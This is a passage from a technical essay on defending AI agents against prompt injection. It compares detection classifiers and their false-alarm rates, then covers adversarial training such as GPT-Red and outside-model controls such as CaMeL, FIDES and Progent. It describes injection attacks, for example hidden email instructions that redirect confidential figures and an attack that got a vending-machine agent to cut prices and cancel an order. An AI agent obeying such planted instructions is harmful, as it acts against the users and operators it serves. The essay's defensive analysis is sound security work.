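| Classifier | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Injections missed, AgentDojo | Injections missed, τ-bench |
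|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 30.6% | 42.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 59.8% | 97.9% | 47.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 99.5% | 89.9% |

A classifier can block a much larger share of tasks than of outputs, because one false alarm is enough to block a task and AgentDojo tasks produced about 3.5 outputs each. In one false alarm, PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

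PIGuard had looked much better in Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which tested it on a benchmark called BIPIA and judged it effective against indirect injection. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught 95% of BIPIA's injections, but Liu also found that its training data included 1,116 examples from the benchmark. None of the attacks in Liu's test appeared in that data, so the high score came mainly from PIGuard having learned to find injections in that kind of document, not from memorising attacks. When the attacks were in τ-bench's product names, it caught 52% of those whose wording it had seen in training and 56% of those it hadn't.

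A buyer should therefore test a filter on the outputs of the agent it will protect. False alarms are easier to predict than detection rates. Classifiers that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other, but detection rates on one benchmark poorly predicted those on the other. The two judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections, fewer than the best classifiers.

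Liu's tests were static, so an adaptive attacker would do better than these figures suggest. The study also left out commercial services. Two vendors, NeuralTrust and Alice, have published rankings that include AWS's and Microsoft's filters, and each put its own product first. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* independently tested three unnamed cloud platforms, but it used chatbot prompts and its tests ended in March 2025. At their strictest settings, the platforms' input filters blocked 53%, 91% and 92% of jailbreaks, and 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of harmless prompts, respectively. The second platform's results show that a filter can block most known jailbreaks while blocking few harmless prompts.

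Biswas also found that ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with thresholds fixed in advance, missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type. On average, the missed attacks scored almost exactly the same as perfectly safe text, so having a person review text with middling scores would catch very few of them.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 items, such as emails and web pages, and 1% of the items are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Of the 10,000 attacks, the filter stops 9,500 and misses 500. Of the 990,000 harmless items, it flags 9,900. That makes 19,400 alerts, and 51% of them are wrong.

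These assumed rates are realistic for a good filter facing known attacks. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), three of the five larger classifiers caught 96% to 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, on a fixed set of 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries. Other measured false-positive rates are both lower and higher than 1%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found a rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, another open filter. But the filters in *PGuard* (2026) flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless real-world text queries on average, and in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless web pages, the lowest rate of any frontier model tested. At 4%, the company's filter would raise 39,600 false alarms, or about four for every attack it stopped.

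The share of items that are attacks matters even more. With the same filter and the same million items, the results would be:

| Share of items that are attacks | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 99% |

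Researchers seldom test detectors on data with few attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at 11 evaluations of detectors that scan records of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When they tested their own detector at an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

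If people review the alerts, it is quite good for only 51% of them to be false alarms. In the first example, analysts would have 19,400 items to check instead of a million, and almost half would be real attacks. Among the items the filter let through, only about one in 2,000 would be an attack, compared with one in 100 before.

When an agent works unsupervised, software has to act on each alert. If it drops every flagged item, the agent loses 9,900 harmless ones, and long tasks suffer most. An agent that reads 30 harmless items for one task would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. If the software only logs the alert, the agent may send the money before anyone reads the log. Microsoft suggests that customers with too many false positives switch from blocking to annotating, or exempt trusted sources from scanning. Either change lets more attacks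 through, and someone has to maintain the list of trusted sources, which Salesforce didn't do with its list of domains.

The software also needs a rule for when the filter fails. In one test in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, any filter answer that was cut short counted as "harmless". Answers were cut short mainly on attacks, and the detection rate fell to 55%. Counting these answers as attacks would have been safer, but then anyone able to trigger them could stop the agent from working.

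The 500 missed attacks reach the agent. The company may accept 500 bad summaries in a million if the agent can only summarise public web pages. But if the agent can make payments from the company's account, one missed attack could cost more than all 9,500 blocked attacks would have.

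## The case for training models to resist manipulation

An attack that gets past a filter still has to work on the model. If the model obeyed 1% of the 500 attacks that the company's filter missed, only five would succeed. AI developers therefore train their models to ignore instructions from anyone without the authority to give them.

### How developers train resistance

The instruction hierarchy ranks the text in a model's context by its source. The system prompt ranks above the user's request, which ranks above anything that arrives through a tool. A developer teaches this ranking by training the model on conversations where lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and rewarding it for following the higher-ranked text. The training also needs conversations where the two agree, or the model may learn to ignore lower-ranked text altogether. In the email example, the attacker's message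 arrives through a tool, so it has the lowest rank. A well-trained model might mention the odd request in its summary, but it would send the figures only to the colleague.

The model has only learned to follow the hierarchy, and no code checks that it does. Early versions were unreliable. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which existing attacks that hadn't been adapted to the model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 would mean complete success.

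StruQ and SecAlign, two academic methods from the same period, tried to give models something like a parameterised query. In StruQ, the application puts the trusted instruction in one channel and outside data in another, and marks the boundary with reserved tokens. Ordinary code deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. StruQ also fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on examples with stray instructions in the data channel and answers that ignore them. SecAlign keeps the two channels but trains the model on a pair of answers for each example, teaching it to prefer the answer that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

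Reported attack success rates for both methods were near zero on static tests, but adaptive attacks later broke both. A fine-tuned model tends to keep instructions separate from data, but it doesn't enforce that separation the way a database parser does.

AI laboratories now generate the attacks for this training automatically, because people can't write enough by hand to train a large model. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a language model to red-team, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The model was rewarded when its attacks, which included prompt injections, succeeded. An attacker trained only on success can keep repeating one kind of attack, so the researchers also rewarded the model for attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

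OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, which trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful injections, while the defenders earned rewards for both resisting them and completing their original tasks, since otherwise they could have scored well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and has kept the attacking model in-house.

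In a copy of a published prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

Developers can also repeat this training after releasing a product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker could try each draft injection in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. It found, for example, an email that made the agent send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users.

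### Why fix the model itself

A company that rents a model can surround it with filters and rules, but only the developer can change how the model reacts to a hostile email. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, but few companies could match an AI lab's red-teaming. Once the developer has trained the model to resist manipulation, every application that uses it has that resistance, including agents whose builders did no security work.

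A single release can also remove most of a known weakness. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". The name suggests text written to look like the model's own reasoning. That would fit the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models identify who is speaking by how a passage sounds. These attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

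Trained judgement can handle cases that are hard to write rules for. For example, if a colleague writes that they are on leave and the figures should go to their deputy, a model can weigh that message against the user's request and the rest of the thread. Training also helps when an attack doesn't involve a forbidden action. If planted text makes an agent give a misleading summary of a contract, a rule about recipients would not catch it. Biswas found that three classifiers missed injections of this kind.

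OpenAI tested whether training GPT-5.6 to resist manipulation had made it suspicious of everything. It found that the model's general capabilities were unaffected and that its resistance did not come from refusing legitimate requests. A content filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items would be unlikely to match that result.

Some people in the security industry go further and predict that model developers will fix prompt injection themselves, leaving little for sellers of AI firewalls to do. They expect most companies to buy from a few developers, who have a strong incentive to fix the flaw and who release new models once or twice a year. An outside filter would have to keep up with these releases and would still raise false alarms, even though each new model would need it less.

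The company from the previous section, whose filter caught 95% of 10,000 attacks and raised 9,900 false alarms, shows how this could happen. If the model obeyed 3.77% of injections, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of OpenAI's tests, 377 of those attacks would have succeeded without the filter. The filter would stop about 358 of them, with about 28 false alarms for each one stopped. If the model obeyed only 0.21%, as GPT-6 Astra did, the filter would stop about 20 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with roughly 500 false alarms for each. This assumes that the filter catches attacks that fool the model as often as it catches the rest, which probably overestimates how many it would stop.

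The prediction covers only cases where a model obeys text it knows comes from an untrusted source. Even a model that ranks its sources perfectly could, like an employee, be fooled by a plausible request from a trusted source, such as a payment instruction sent from a colleague's hijacked account.

### What the developers' tests show

Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety. The table below gives recent results for indirect injection. The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Anthropic figures from a summary of the Claude Fable 5 card by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

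| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average for one attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average for one attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
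| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

Astra failed about 18 times less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test, but only about three times less often on attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The two tests count attempts differently, but that explains little of the gap. A more likely reason is that OpenAI's test uses the same family of automated attackers that Astra was trained against. The Gray Swan figure is the better guide to how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers, but it comes from a fixed set of 1,810 attacks that nobody had adapted to Astra, and the version of Astra tested had additional safeguards switched on.

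Direct injection now succeeds much less often than indirect injection in these tests. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts. In another test, a browsing agent came across a message board full of improper instructions that appeared to come from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

The choice of model within a generation matters too. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI used the same test for both, GPT-6 Sol failed almost 14 times as often as Astra. In the previous generation, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was slightly easier to hijack than its less capable relatives, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Debenedetti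 and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024, but Astra's result suggests that training can reverse it.

Anthropic's results have improved as well, but not on every test with every release. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. On coding and computer-use tests, however, it was more resistant than one older model but less resistant than another. Anthropic announced an upgrade in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so Fable 5 is no longer its latest model.

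Comparing results across system cards is risky. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a coding environment. The table gives a success rate of 2.09% against the later Opus 4.8. A harder test or a stronger attacker seems a more likely explanation than the newer model being easier to fool. Results also vary with how the agent is used. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company that read only the coding result would underestimate the risk to an agent that clicks through websites.

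The evidence for Google's models is weaker. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of business tasks is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. That would make Carbon unusually resistant, but the claim also advertises PromptArmor's skill at breaking models, and it doesn't include a success rate for a given number of attempts.

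### What repeated attempts show

The clearest published example of an attacker's chances growing with repeated attempts comes from tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in coding environments. Narisetty and colleagues report that Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, or 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent with the same chance of success.

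One possible reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose that 63% of the scenarios are breakable, with a 7.5% chance of success on each attempt, and the other 37% never break. This simple model fits the measurements almost exactly:

| Attempts | Independent, 4.7% each | 63% of scenarios breakable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
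| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

Another possible reason is that an attacker's later attempts resemble the earlier ones, so a model that resisted the first few will probably resist the rest. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found a similar pattern with jailbreaks: an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal usually succeeded within one or two rewrites or not at all. Repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 in computer use also succeeded less often than independent attempts would. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed 86% of the time. In practice, at least one in 200 succeeded only 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

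This is good news for defenders, but it supports only limited conclusions. Limiting attempts helps, because Opus 4.5 was far safer against one attempt than against a hundred. Defenders can also reject the claim that a persistent attacker must soon succeed against any model with a nonzero failure rate.

The 37% of scenarios that withstood a hundred attempts might still be unsafe. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, a hundred attempts on one scenario would almost always fail, but 10,000 attempts on each would break about 63% of them. A company also can't tell from an average whether its own agent resembles the scenarios that withstood the attempts or the ones that broke.

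An average over attempts leaves out even more, because it doesn't show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. If Fable 5's 0.41% is such an average, then 200 attempts per scenario would produce 0.82 successes per scenario. Those successes could all fall in 0.41% of the scenarios or be spread over as many as 82% of them. The difference matters to a company that loses money the first time an attack works.

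A defender may also see only a small fraction of an attacker's attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item, order another to sell for 50 cents and cancel a customer's order. Limiting failed attempts on the real machine would not have prevented the practice on the copy. Thousands of companies use the same few models, and every application built on a model shares its resistance and its remaining weaknesses. An attacker can therefore practise on one agent and then attack many similar ones.

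### OpenAI's doubts about a complete fix

In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. It expected attackers to keep adapting and said the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Narisetty and colleagues read this as a concession about training in general. They argue that a defence that fails more often under repeated attempts reduces the number of incidents but does not cap it.

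OpenAI made that statement before it released the models trained with GPT-Red, but its later publications don't suggest that it has changed its mind. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still comparing injection to social engineering against employees in March 2026. OpenAI said in its July post on GPT-Red that further training had turned up new attacks that broke existing models, and that it would keep using human testers, layered safeguards and monitoring. The Astra card calls the model's resistance to direct injection "saturated", but this means that the test has become too easy to show further progress.

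OpenAI and the people who expect developers to fix injection may disagree less than they appear to. Injection could become so rare that few companies would pay for a separate filter, but still succeed often enough to matter for an agent that can move money. Consistent with this view, OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check what it is about to do before they confirm a purchase or an email.

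## The case for enforcing rules outside the model

Some researchers who work on securing agents that can move money assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model. They let the model propose actions, but ordinary code decides which ones take effect. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it could also do because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection. The designer therefore has to limit what the agent can do at each point in a task.

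*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a simple argument for deciding outside the model whether an agent may take an action. It describes two runs of an agent in which the model receives exactly the same words. The document the agent is reading was written by an employee with authority over the action in the first run, and by an attacker in the second. A deterministic defence that sees only those words and the user's request must make the same decision both times, so it either permits an unauthorised action or blocks a legitimate one. Better training can't solve this, because the runs differ only in who wrote the document, but the systems around the model can record the author.

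Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that rules alone can't decide what an agent should do. If an agent has permission both to archive a message and to reply to it, it can't tell from those permissions which one the user wants. It still needs a model to choose among the permitted actions.

Four designs published between 2023 and 2025 enforce rules outside the model in different ways. Willison's dual-model pattern keeps untrusted text away from the model that calls tools. CaMeL and FIDES also track where data came from, and Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules.

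### Separating reading from acting

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tool calls and passes data between the models.

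The email assistant from the earlier example, which has to summarise today's messages and send the sales figures to a colleague, would work like this:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for today's messages. The controller fetches them, stores them under the name $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the messages to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2.
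4. The privileged model asks the controller to email the figures to the colleague and to show $VAR2 to the user.

The attacker's message reaches only the quarantined model, in step 3. Even if that model follows the message's instructions, it cannot send an email, so the most it can do is write a misleading summary.

Willison allows one exception to the separation. The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model if code can verify that it is one of a fixed set of options, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but can't use it to pass on a new instruction.

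Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

It also had a flaw that Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the figures to "the address my colleague gave this morning". The privileged model can't read the messages, so it has to get the address from the quarantined model, and the attacker's message could make that model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the figures to the attacker without seeing the address, even though every step matched the user's request.

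### Tracking the source of each value

Google DeepMind's solution was CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", which it presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model now writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The program is in a restricted version of Python. For the request above, it might look like this:

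```
messages = get_messages(date="today")
summary  = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
address  = quarantined_model("Find my colleague's address", messages)
figures  = get_file("sales figures")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=figures)
show_user(summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line. The attacker can't add a line, because the program was complete before the agent opened the attacker's message. The interpreter also records which values each new value came from. Since `address` came from `messages`, which contains text from outsiders, it counts as untrusted too.

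CaMeL stores this information in tags called capabilities, which record a value's source and who may read it. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which granted access to a file, CaMeL's describe a piece of data. The interpreter checks them against a policy before each tool call. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a policy that always lets the agent fetch an email but lets it send one only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient isn't trusted, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

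The user named the colleague in the original request, so the email would go out without a prompt. In the version above, the interpreter would stop at `send_email` and prompt the user about the address. The tags for permitted readers also let the interpreter check whether the recipient may see the sales figures.

The design also helps privacy. Because the privileged model never receives the emails, a company could use a large cloud model to write the program and a smaller model on its own computers to read the emails. The cloud provider would then receive the user's request but none of the company's emails.

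Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the injection attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded on AgentDojo, though the agent completed fewer tasks. CaMeL's developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. They warn that users have to write and maintain the policies, and may start approving everything if they get too many approval requests.

A fixed program also limits what the agent can learn as it works. The program above has no step for acting on the message from the colleague on leave, who wanted the figures sent to their deputy.

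### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System (FIDES). FIDES labels every piece of data with its provenance and uses the labels to decide which tool calls may run. It lets the model choose its next step after each tool result.

In the simplest version, each label is a pair (*i*, *c*). The trust part *i* is either T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the secrecy part *c* is either L for public or H for secret. The labels have an order, T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, in which the label on the right is the more restrictive. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

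(*i*₁, *c*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *c*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂),

where ⊔ selects the more restrictive of two values. Combined data therefore takes the lowest trust and the strictest secrecy of its parts. A summary of nine trusted messages and one untrusted message is untrusted.

The secrecy part can also be a list of permitted readers, and ⊔ then keeps only the people on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

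The same rule applies to the model's output. FIDES can't determine which sentences in the context influenced an answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of all of them.

Before each tool call, a policy check tests whether the call's label is acceptable. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trust policy covers consequential calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. It requires ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ to be trusted, where ℓ₀ is the label on the decision to make the call and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments. The secrecy policy covers calls that send data out. It requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the data.

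The table shows how both policies apply to the email assistant, assuming that only the sales team may read the figures and that the colleague is on that team.

| Proposed call | Is the call trusted? | May the recipient read the figures? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the figures to the colleague before the model has read the messages | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Send the figures to the colleague after the model has read the messages | No | Yes | Blocked by the trust policy |
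| Send the figures to the attacker after the model has read the messages | No | No | Blocked by both policies |
| Send the figures to an outside address that the user typed | Yes | No | Blocked by the secrecy policy |

A company could allow the call in the last row by using only the trust policy. Costa and colleagues point out that the agent would then send a secret only on a trusted instruction, so the company could assume that the user meant to send it.

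The second row shows that once the model has read a single outside message, the assistant can't send any email, including the one the user asked for. FIDES avoids this by using Willison's variables. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Data that wouldn't change the context's label stays visible, so the model can plan with it. The policy can also set different rules for different arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body. The assistant could then email a summary of outside messages to an address the user supplied.

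Sometimes the model's next step depends on what the hidden data contains. For example, a user might ask the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. FIDES can have a quarantined model check for a request and restrict its answer to yes or no. The label records this restriction, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting's details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still get a bogus meeting into the calendar, but anyone who can send ordinary meeting requests could do that anyway.

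Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent's actions depend on what it reads. They did in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the trust policy is meant to stop.

In a security test of FIDES with policy checks switched off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks were therefore enough to stop every attack, and FIDES's variables are useful because they let an agent do more work under the policies.

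"None" means that no attack broke the policies. Costa and colleagues excluded cases where the benchmark counted a blocked call as a successful attack, and also some where the attacker changed only text or took an action that the policies allowed. They had also labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company would choose the right labels.

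Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation, the labels spread automatically through tool calls, and the framework checks them before a sensitive tool runs.

### Rules on tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, rather than tracking data. Because it needs only the calls, a developer can place it between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires a new kind of agent. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check built-in tools whose calls don't pass through it.

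For the email request, the rules might allow the agent to:

- list messages, if the date is today;
- read the file that contains the sales figures;
- send an email, if the recipient is the colleague.

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A company can also add rules that forbid certain calls in every task, and these override the rules for a particular request. The attacker's message still reaches the main model and may persuade it to send the figures elsewhere. No rule would allow that call, so Progent would block it and return an error explaining why. The agent could then go back to the user's task.

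Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. Its only inputs at that stage are the user's request and the list of tools, and an attacker has had no chance to influence either. But the agent may later need more permissions. If the colleague turns out to be on leave, for example, the agent needs a rule that allows an email to the deputy.

The language model can propose new rules as the agent works, and this time it may have read the attacker's text. Progent therefore checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the present policy *P* allows, then a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

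*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Progent automatically applies updates that only narrow the agent's permissions. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval from the user or from a setting that the user has chosen. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of calls the agent can make never grows without approval. In the email example, Progent would ask for approval before allowing an email to either the deputy or the attacker's address. The solver can establish that both are new permissions, but somebody still has to judge which one is legitimate. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

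Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests were static and used GPT-4o to run the agent and to write the rules.

Those figures come from a setting that imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. Monotonic confinement gives no protection in that setting, so the low rates also depended on which rules the language model proposed. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time when the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion.

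On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. The language model had written rules that allowed the attack tools, and Progent enforced those rules correctly. With rules written by people, the attack success rate was zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

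How well rules work also depends on which tools they cover. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, tested adaptations of CaMeL and Progent that controlled shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Neither gave a measurable security gain, though this result applies only to the study's own adaptations. One possible reason is that shell commands are much harder to write rules for than a tool that only sends email, where a rule can simply check the recipient's address. A permitted shell command can run another program with effects of its own.

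### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models, so they recommend agents that do less. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to achieve this, including Willison's pattern and the approach used in CaMeL.

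| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A support chatbot links to a customer's last order | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | An assistant reads today's calendar and emails it to the user's boss | Change the text of the email |
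| LLM map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | An agent finds invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted data only by name, and a quarantined model reads it | An agent finds an address in a document and sends an email to it | Change the address |
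| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | A program fetches the calendar, has a model format it and emails the result | Change the text of the email |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | A car dealer's chatbot turns a question into a database query and answers from the results | Influence the query |

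The last pattern protects against direct injection. A customer might try to talk the car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system removes the customer's prompt from the context before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual-model pattern for an email and calendar assistant. They expect the assistant to lose little usefulness, because which actions it takes, and in what order, should very rarely depend on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues' figure of 5% for office tasks supports this, but the figure of 44% for banking suggests that other agents would lose much more. Wang and colleagues criticize benchmarks because their user prompts specify most tasks completely, so even 5% may be too low for real offices.

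A fixed plan doesn't control the contents of each step. Suppose a user asks the assistant to reply to an attacker's email with the information it requests. A hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant look up other confidential information and conceal it in the reply. The assistant would still follow the plan and write to the correct person. FIDES's secrecy policy could stop the reply if the labels were right, because the attacker would not be allowed to read the confidential information. Progent's rule about recipients would allow the reply.

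### Checking everyone who influenced an action

CaMeL and FIDES need someone to decide which data to trust. Conflux, a design Buckley and Schroeder de Witt published in November 2026, instead uses the permissions an organisation has already given its staff. It checks whether everyone whose information influenced an action has permission to take that action.

In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. Both of them influence the update, so Conflux allows it only if both have permission to update that record. In symbols, let *D* be the set of people whose information influenced an action *a*, and let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that person *u* may take that action. Conflux permits the action only if the system knows everyone in *D*, the set isn't empty, and

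*P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *D*.

Adding a person to *D* can remove permissions but never add any. Ava can't gain Ben's permissions by reading his report, and an attacker can't gain Ava's by sending her an email.

Under this rule, the order of work matters. If the email assistant opened the inbox first, every sender, including the attacker, would belong to *D* from then on. The attacker has no permission to send email from the user's account, so Conflux would block the email to the colleague as well as the one to the attacker. The assistant could avoid this by sending the figures before reading the messages, or by reading the messages in a separate branch of the task. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning.

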